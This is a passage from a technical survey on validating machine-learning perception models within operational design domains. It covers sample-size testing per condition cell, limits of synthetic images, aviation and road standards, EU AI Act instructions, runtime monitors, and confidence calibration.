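The stated range includes the eight cells with no misses. It excludes the cell with no photographs and the two cells with one miss, although the detector may well be good enough in those two. As in the taxiing proof, a cell that hasn't passed isn't necessarily unsafe. But the 38 misses in the dry cell below 1 lux leave no real doubt that the miss rate there is above 1%.

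The eight cells form a staircase because the amount of light the detector needs depends on the rain. A simpler rule, "at least 10 lux and at most 7.5 mm of rain an hour", would be easier for a driver to remember. It excludes two of the eight cells, and the developers have to decide whether that matters.

A cell can also be too wide. Suppose a tenth of the photographs in a cell come from its darkest part, and the detector misses 8% of the cars in those photographs but none in the rest. Its miss rate for the cell is about 0.8%, within the limit. In a town where every street is that dark, the detector would miss 8%. The developers should check where in each cell the misses occur, and use narrower cells where the miss rate changes quickly.

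### Why searched images can't give a rate

The 597 photographs are a random sample of each cell. Most of the methods described earlier, from TACTIC to DESIGNATE, instead search for images on which a model fails. As with boundary searches, the share of failures among their images therefore doesn't estimate the model's failure rate.

A failure found by a search can still justify excluding a cell. If a search shows that the detector misses cars behind reflections on a wet road, the developers can exclude heavy rain at night without knowing how often this happens. Wrongly excluding the cell would make the vehicle available on fewer nights, whereas wrongly including it could cause a crash, so it makes sense to require less evidence for excluding a cell than for including one. If losing the cell would be expensive, the developers can measure the miss rate on a random sample of wet roads at night.

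A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the detector works. The search may have made 10,000 small variations of only 12 scenes. If those scenes leave out a whole group of images, such as cars seen from the side, more variations will not reveal faults in that group. Even if the 12 scenes were a random sample, success on all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 22%. The developers can check the search by planting a known fault in a copy of the detector, as Metzen and colleagues did with classifiers, and seeing whether the search finds it. A successful check shows only that the search can find that type of fault.

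Some searches take account of how likely each failure is. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, looked for the most likely failures in a system that uses lidar, a laser scanner, to track vehicles and predict their paths. The search adds simulated rain to recorded driving, one moment at a time, and receives a reward equal to

$$\sum_t \log p(a_t)$$

where $p(a_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at time $t$. There is a large penalty if the drive ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so three mild disturbances with a probability of 0.2 each (0.008 together) beat a single severe one with a probability of 0.001.

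On 123 recorded scenes, with rain of 20 to 40 mm an hour, this search had a "failure rate" of 51%, compared with 25% for a baseline that chose disturbances at random. The rate measures how well the search found failures when allowed up to 2,000 iterations on each scene. It doesn't mean that the lidar system would fail on half of all drives in such rain.

Likely failures are a better guide to what developers should fix first, because a vehicle is more likely to meet them. But developers can't work out the overall failure rate from the probability of the most likely failure alone, even if that probability is accurate. The rate also depends on all the less likely failures, whose number is unknown and may be in the millions.

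### The penalty for an imperfect generator

Suppose the developers can't photograph enough cars in heavy rain, so they take a random sample of 597 generated images instead. Random sampling solves the search problem, but the generated images may differ from what the camera would record.

The *total variation distance* measures how much this could matter. Let $P$ be the distribution of real labelled images in a cell and $Q$ the distribution of generated ones. For any set of images $A$, $P(A)$ is the share of real images that belong to it and $Q(A)$ is the share of generated ones. The distance is the largest possible gap between the two:

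$$d(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

Now let $A$ be the set of images that the detector gets wrong. Then $P(A)$ is its real miss rate and $Q(A)$ its miss rate on generated images. The gap between them can't exceed the largest gap for any set, so

$$P(A) \le Q(A) + d(P,Q)$$

If the tests show that the detector misses at most 1% of cars in generated images, and the distance is 0.05, its miss rate on real images could be as high as 6%.

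The following cell shows how this could happen.

| Type of image | Share of real images | Share of generated images | Detector's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wet road | 60% | 65% | 0% |
| Reflections on the road | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| Headlight glare | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Spray from other vehicles | 5% | 0% | 100% |

For separate types like these, the distance is half the sum of the differences in share, or 0.05. The detector misses 4% of 25%, or 1%, of cars in the generated images. In the real images, it misses the same 1% plus all the cars in spray, which are another 5% of cars. The generator never draws spray, so more generated images wouldn't help.

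The penalty makes a 1% limit very hard to meet. With a distance of 0.05, a cell can't pass even if the detector makes no mistakes on generated images. With a distance of 0.005, the detector's miss rate on generated images has to be at most 0.5%, so a single cell needs 598 images without a miss instead of 299.

No current generator is likely to come with a proven distance this small. The distance also sets the best score that any discriminator could reach. Given an equal mix of real and generated images, a perfect discriminator is right with probability

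$$\frac{1+d(P,Q)}{2}$$

With a distance of 0.05, even the best possible discriminator would be right only 52.5% of the time. If the developers train a network that distinguishes generated images from real ones with 90% accuracy on new images, the distance must be about 0.8 or more, and the bound is too loose to be useful. If the network fails to distinguish them, that doesn't prove the distance is small, because a better network might succeed. FID doesn't limit the distance either, because it compares only the averages and covariances of features.

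However, the bound is based on the worst case for the failures. A faint pattern in the generated pixels could make the distance close to 1 without affecting the detector. The two miss rates would then be equal, but the developers could learn this only by testing the detector on real images.

### Checking the rest with some real cells

The developers have real photographs for some cells, so they can compare the detector's miss rates on real and generated images in those cells. If the rates agree, they might trust the generated images in neighbouring cells. They can't measure the total variation distance, so they would instead be assuming that the generator is no worse in the neighbouring cells than in the ones they checked.

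That assumption is weakest for the cells without photographs, which is where the developers need it most. Photographs are easiest to get in good light and little rain, whereas these cells are dark and very wet, and the generator has had the fewest examples of such conditions to learn from. The error may also differ between conditions. In Loiseau and colleagues' study of segmentation models, scores on generated images were too low for snow and seemed to be too high for night. The developers should therefore check the generator in the most extreme cells they can photograph, and hold one of them back to test whether the others predict its gap correctly.

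Measuring a small gap also takes many photographs. With 597 real and 597 generated images and a miss rate of about 1% on each, the margin of error for the difference is 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the limit. Quadrupling the number of images of each kind only halves the margin. Making each generated image from one of the real scenes would help, because differences between streets would then partly cancel out.

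A comparison of this size can reveal a badly wrong generator, such as the GAN that produced rain in which Tijink and colleagues' segmentation models scored about as well as in clear weather. But it can't show that generated images are accurate enough to admit a cell at a limit of 1%.

Generated images are more useful for choosing which cells to photograph. Suppose the developers test generated images first, and the detector misses many cars in nine of the 20 cells. After checking that the cars are visible in those images, they leave out the nine cells and photograph only the other 11. Bonferroni's correction now covers 11 claims instead of 20, so each cell needs 537 photographs, for a total of 5,907, about half of the original 11,940. The statistics remain valid because the developers use the generated images only to choose which cells to test, then judge whether each cell passes from the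 photographs alone.

### How aviation and road transport state the conditions

Regulators and standards bodies have so far written more about the ODD than about the usability domain. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the *operational domain*, which gives the conditions for the whole system, from the ODD, which refines them for the part that contains the machine-learning model. EASA added this second level because conditions written for a whole system aren't detailed enough for choosing training data.

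In vision-based landing, a model finds the runway in a camera image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Cappi and colleagues refined the conditions for a landing system into requirements on the image. They used the camera's geometry to convert the aircraft's position into the position and shape of the runway in the image.

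A simplified calculation shows the idea. If a camera has a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 m wide appears

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 45}{3{,}000} = 30$$

pixels wide from 3 km away. A pilot can check the distance, and an engineer can check whether the test set contains enough runways around 30 pixels wide. The conversion also reveals gaps, because a runway 30 m wide would look equally wide from only 2 km.

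*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines an aviation ODD through the model's data. It contrasts this with self-driving vehicles, whose developers usually start from driving scenarios.

Under EASA's guidance, test data should cover the whole ODD, but according to Stefani and colleagues the guidance doesn't specify how to demonstrate that coverage. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes a similar point about EASA's objectives in general and proposes deriving the ODD in stages from a description of how people will use the system.

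Stefani and colleagues' own answer is to require at least one data point in every remaining cell:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{number of cells with at least one data point}}{\text{number of cells}} = 1$$

This is a much weaker requirement than 597 photographs without a miss. One success in a cell shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate there is below 95%, and a cell counts as covered even if the system fails in it. Stefani and colleagues say that coverage is a precondition for correct behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Measuring coverage is still a useful first check because it identifies conditions that nobody has tested.

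Road transport has separate documents for describing operating conditions and for the safety of the AI model. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, divides an automated vehicle's ODD into scenery, such as the type of road; environmental conditions, such as light and rain; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is a framework for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covering safety requirements, data quality, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. A developer could use ISO 34503 to name the light and rain bands, and ISO/PAS 8800 to organise the evidence that the detector works in them.

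### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

For a complex system, experts may not know how all the conditions depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., January 2026), by some of the same DLR researchers, derives the ODD from records of past operation.

Each record is a point, such as a combination of altitude, speed and time. The program surrounds every point $x_i$ with a bell-shaped *affinity* $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines them:

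$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If a new condition has an affinity of 0.6 to one record and 0.5 to another, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conditions close to many records score near 1. The full procedure is as follows:

1. The program sets some records aside and removes duplicates from the rest.
2. It sets the width of each bell from the distance to the nearest other record, so that isolated points have little influence.
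3. If engineers have marked some conditions as outside the ODD, it narrows the nearby bells until those conditions have a very low affinity.
4. It uses the records set aside to choose a threshold, so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future records, such as 10%.

An easier method is to draw the smallest convex shape around all the records, but this can include large areas with no data. For the car detector, a shape drawn around records of dry nights and wet days would also include drizzle at dusk, even if no records covered it. In a test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the data. The convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of points from the missing region, compared with 4.2% for their method and 0.55% once they marked the region as excluded.

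They also compared the derived ODDs of two such systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, with the known ODDs. Over 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODDs. But at the 10% threshold, it found only 59% of the vertical ODD's test points and 46% of the horizontal one's, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either.

Christensen and colleagues state that the derived ODD covers conditions where data are dense, which are not necessarily conditions where operation is safe. If a fleet has often driven on unlit streets, the ODD will include them, however many cars the detector misses there. The derived ODD is therefore closer to the training distribution than to a usability domain.

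A developer could bring it closer by entering only conditions in which the detector passed and marking the failures as excluded. But one correct detection at a point gives almost no information about the miss rate there, so the developer would still have to group the results into cells or pool them in some other way.

### What the instructions have to say

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions for use. Among other things, these must state:

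- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, including the measure of accuracy
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that performance
- any known or foreseeable circumstances in which intended use or predictable misuse may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input data it needs
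- the measures for human oversight

The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or number of tests, or require a grid of conditions. A provider could follow its outline by writing "97.8% accurate on our test set, less in poor visibility", but this would hardly help anyone decide whether to drive on a given night. A usability domain lets the provider be more specific. For the car detector, the provider could write, "Use only with at least 10 lux at the road surface and at most 7.5 mm of rain an hour. In each of six combinations of light and rain within these limits, the detector missed none of 597 cars up to 60 m away. On dry roads below 1 lux, it missed 6%."

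Article 13 was due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws cover.

Article 13 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. The EU will instead bring the same requirements into its separate laws for vehicles and aviation. For aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 13. EASA (2026) reports that it published this proposal in November 2025 and a draft of its next concept paper in June 2026. The draft extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August.

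## Keeping a model within its range in operation

The instructions for the car detector allow its use with at least 10 lux at the road and at most 7.5 mm of rain an hour. Few drivers could judge either figure by eye, and the light can change from one street to the next. The vehicle therefore needs a *runtime monitor*, a program that runs alongside the detector and checks whether the vehicle may rely on the detector. If not, the vehicle hands control to the driver or switches to a safer mode.

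### Three things to check

A monitor can check the external conditions, how closely the image resembles the training data, or the model's own confidence.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| External conditions, from a light sensor, rain gauge or map | The vehicle turns into an unlit street, where the detector misses many cars | Mud on the lens hides a car on a bright, dry day |
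| Resemblance to the training images | Mud on the lens hides a car | The detector misses a grey car against a grey wall in an ordinary street |
| The model's confidence | The detector reports a shadow as a car, with a confidence of only 0.4 | The detector draws no box around a car, so there is no confidence to check |

Like DeepRoad's input check, the resemblance check can reject images that the model handles well. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong outputs rather than how well it detects unfamiliar images.

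### Monitoring a runway detector

Dario and colleagues did this for the runway detector in a vision-based landing system. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Each image showed one runway, and the output counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. To count as a detection, a box had to overlap the runway with an IoU of at least 0.7.

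They ran three monitors in sequence:

1. The condition check compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal approach, such as being at most 3 nautical miles from the runway and 4° to either side. The stated conditions also require clear daylight, but the images came without weather data, so the monitor couldn't check this.
2. The resemblance check measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
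3. The output check examines the numbers that the detector computes just before its final answer. It groups the numbers from correct training detections and records the range of each number in each group. If one group's two numbers lie between 2 and 5 and between −1 and 1, a new detection with the numbers 4 and 0 passes. One with 4 and 3 fails unless it fits another group.

The last column below is calculated from the others. The other figures are shares of all test images.

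| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Resemblance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors, equal to 8.2% of all images, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. Three independent random monitors with the same individual rejection rates would also have caught more errors together than any one of them alone, about 8.6% of all images, so the larger combined gain is not necessarily a sign that the checks complement each other, as Dario and colleagues take it to be.

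The detector was wrong on 22% of images outside the approach limits and 20% of those inside. The limits describe where the aircraft is supposed to fly and were not derived from the detector's test results. A monitor can therefore enforce an operational design domain (ODD) perfectly and still barely reduce the error rate.

Of the images the output check rejected, 38% contained errors, the highest share for any check. However, the reported precision and recall imply that the detector drew no box on at least 10% of images. These were all errors, and the output check caught too few errors to have rejected most of them.

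Dario and colleagues also applied five filters to the test images at three levels of severity. The condition check did not help with these images, because the filters left the position data unchanged.

| Filter | Wrong outputs | Caught by resemblance check | Correct outputs rejected by resemblance check | Caught by output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% |
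| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |

The resemblance check caught every error in the noisy images because it rejected practically every noisy image. It rejected 19% of images with medium frosted blur, the same share as for unfiltered images, although the blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

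### Rules that people can read

If a monitor rejects an image because an internal number was out of range, engineers don't learn which conditions to avoid. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) present a monitor that learns readable rules. They ran an object detector on street photographs from BDD100K and recorded whether it missed anything, along with the weather, type of street, time of day and measures such as brightness and contrast.

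Their program groups photographs taken in similar conditions. Each group has a typical example, $p$, and the program scores how well new conditions, $o$, fit the group:

$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1+\|o-p\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how spread out the group is. Conditions identical to the example score 1, those $\sigma$ away score 0.5, and those $2\sigma$ away score 0.2. Such rules are called *fuzzy* because conditions can partly belong to a group. Each group's rule predicts whether the detector will make an error.

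The program learned ten rules from 6,127 photographs. Two of the rules predicted errors, one for very dark city streets on clear nights and one for city streets on some overcast days. Salvi and colleagues turned the rules into an ODD description that follows ISO 34503. But the description excludes the two conditions by exact values, such as a brightness of 18.167, so a reader can't tell whether a brightness of 19 is acceptable. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single example may not represent its group well.

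In tests on new photographs within this ODD, the fuzzy monitor caught errors in 1.8% of images, missed them in 39.7% and wrongly rejected 1.4%. A monitor that decided at random caught errors in 20.2%, missed them in 19.4% and wrongly rejected 23.6%. In a test that counted only failures to detect a stopped car ahead, the fuzzy monitor caught none of them.

According to the abstract, this monitor increases safety more than others do, but in both tests it had the smallest safety gain of the five compared. Its advantage was raising the fewest false alarms. The figures are also inconsistent, because the errors caught and missed should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%. Even at the lowest total, the detector missed something in two fifths of images taken in supposedly reliable conditions. The rules can suggest conditions to test, but they don't establish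 a usability domain.

### Vision-language models as sensors

A camera can show conditions that a rain gauge can't detect, such as worn lane markings or a sign hidden by leaves. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could recognise operating conditions from camera images without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including weather, road markings, signs and scenery.

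GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. Given one list of all 232 conditions, the model found the right one in 40% of images. Splitting the task among five prompts, each written for a different kind of expert and with instructions to reason step by step, raised recall to 73%. Asking the model to check its first answer lowered recall to 36%.

They then compared four models using the best prompt, and also tested the models on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs with more common features, such as roads and buildings.

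| Model | Recall, all 232 conditions | Recall, weather | Precision, Mapillary | Recall, Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The weather figures come from only 120 images, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o is about 63% to 79%, and the top three models may be equally good. The figures for the 232 conditions may also be slightly high, because the researchers chose the best of nine prompts using the same images. They didn't measure false alarms on this set, since each image had a label for only its main condition.

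Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a vehicle to rely on these models alone. They suggest using the models to inspect a route in advance, when people can correct mistakes. All four models have successors, which may do better. But even a model that always recognised "heavy rain" wouldn't show whether the rainfall was above 7.5 mm an hour, so the car detector would still need a rain gauge.

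### When a classifier should abstain

In *selective classification*, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies the same idea under the broader name of selective prediction.

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 handwritten digits from forms and gets 70 wrong. A clerk reads any digit on which it abstains. The developers sort the results by confidence:

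| Confidence | Digits | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 200 | 7 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 120 | 20 |
| Below 0.60 | 80 | 40 |

They can then compare thresholds:

| Threshold | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Correct answers sent to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.0% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 92% | 3.3% | 40 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 1.3% | 140 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5% | 333 |

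Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents seven more errors but gives the clerk another 200 digits to read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error and of the clerk's time. The developers should confirm the error rate on new forms, because they used these to choose the threshold.

Abstaining does little harm here because the form can be processed later. But Ünal and colleagues point out that an unnecessary switch to a fallback can itself be dangerous on a busy road.

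### Making confidence mean what it says

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. Suppose a developer allows an error rate of 1% and sets the confidence threshold at 0.99. If the model is overconfident and gets only 95% of the images that pass the threshold right, its error rate on them will be 5%, five times the limit. The developer can avoid this by choosing the threshold from measured errors, as in the digit example, or by calibrating the model first.

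The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the images into $B$ bins by confidence and computes

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|acc(b)-conf(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $acc(b)$ and $conf(b)$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 800 images have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93, and another 200 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

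*Histogram binning* corrects a classifier's confidence by replacing it with the accuracy measured on images in the same confidence bin. If the classifier got 450 of 500 images right in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, a new image with a confidence of 0.65 gets 0.9 instead. The standard version does this separately for each class, which works badly when there are many classes. With 25,000 images and 1,000 classes, each class has only about 25 examples.

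Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, replace these separate problems with a single question, "Is the prediction correct?" For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the same 25,000 images then provide 20,000 examples of "yes" and 5,000 of "no". The method, called *Top-versus-All*, changes only the confidence, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

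For a group of ResNet classifiers on ImageNet, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.26% before calibration, 7.49% after standard histogram binning and 0.55% after binning with Top-versus-All. The improvement was smaller on datasets with few classes. Most of the ImageNet classifiers were underconfident, so a fixed confidence threshold would have made them abstain too often.

A drawback of histogram binning for selective classification is that every image in a bin gets the same confidence, so a threshold can't separate the predictions in that bin that are more likely to be correct from the rest. Le Coz and colleagues therefore recommend temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases, when a system has to rank images by confidence.

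Calibration can also hide differences between conditions. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 images and gets 90 right, 85 of the 90 taken by day and 5 of the 10 taken at night. It is calibrated overall but badly overconfident at night. Le Coz and colleagues drew their calibration and test images from the same collections, so their results don't show how well the correction works when conditions change. Loiseau and colleagues tested this for segmentation models and found that calibrating on generated images of bad weather usually helped in real bad weather.

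### Testing the monitor with generated images

Developers can test a monitor with the same kinds of generated image they use to test a model. They could turn labelled images of daytime streets into progressively darker ones and run the car detector and its monitor on each. The most important images are those in which the detector misses a visible car and the monitor still accepts the output. To include the condition check, they would also have to supply a light reading for each image, since generated images don't come with one.

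A monitor trained on generated images may learn to recognise the generator's output instead of the condition the images show. For example, if all its acceptable training images are real daytime photographs and all its unacceptable ones are dark streets made by a GAN, the monitor could separate them perfectly by a faint pattern that the GAN leaves in every image. It could then accept a real dark street because the pattern is missing.

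Research on detecting AI-generated images shows that such patterns exist and that networks rely on them. *GenSyn10* (2026) reports that generated images differ systematically from real ones, partly in ways specific to the generator's design. According to *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026), detectors trained on one generator tend to classify images without that generator's traces as real. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), a network trained on GAN images was better at detecting GAN images than a detector trained on a different collection, but worse at detecting images from several other kinds of generator. These networks were meant to find generated images, whereas a condition monitor would pick up the traces unintentionally.

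Developers can check for this by running the GAN on daytime streets without changing the time of day. Here are invented results for two monitors:

| Images | Rejected by monitor A | Rejected by monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Real streets by day | 3% | 4% |
| Generated streets by day | 94% | 6% |
| Generated dark streets | 98% | 96% |
| Real dark streets | 12% | 91% |

Monitor A looks slightly better when tested only on real daytime streets and generated dark streets. The generated daytime streets show that it is responding to traces left by the GAN, and it would let the detector operate on most real dark streets. Putting the daytime training images through the same GAN would prevent this, because both groups would then contain the traces. The developers would still need some real photographs of dark streets to confirm that the monitor rejects them.

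The runway monitors could fail in the opposite way. On a real aircraft, the resemblance check might reject ordinary camera images because their brightness or amount of edges differs from that of the Google Earth images used to set its limits. Dario and colleagues left real landing footage out of the test because the detector had been trained only on synthetic images.
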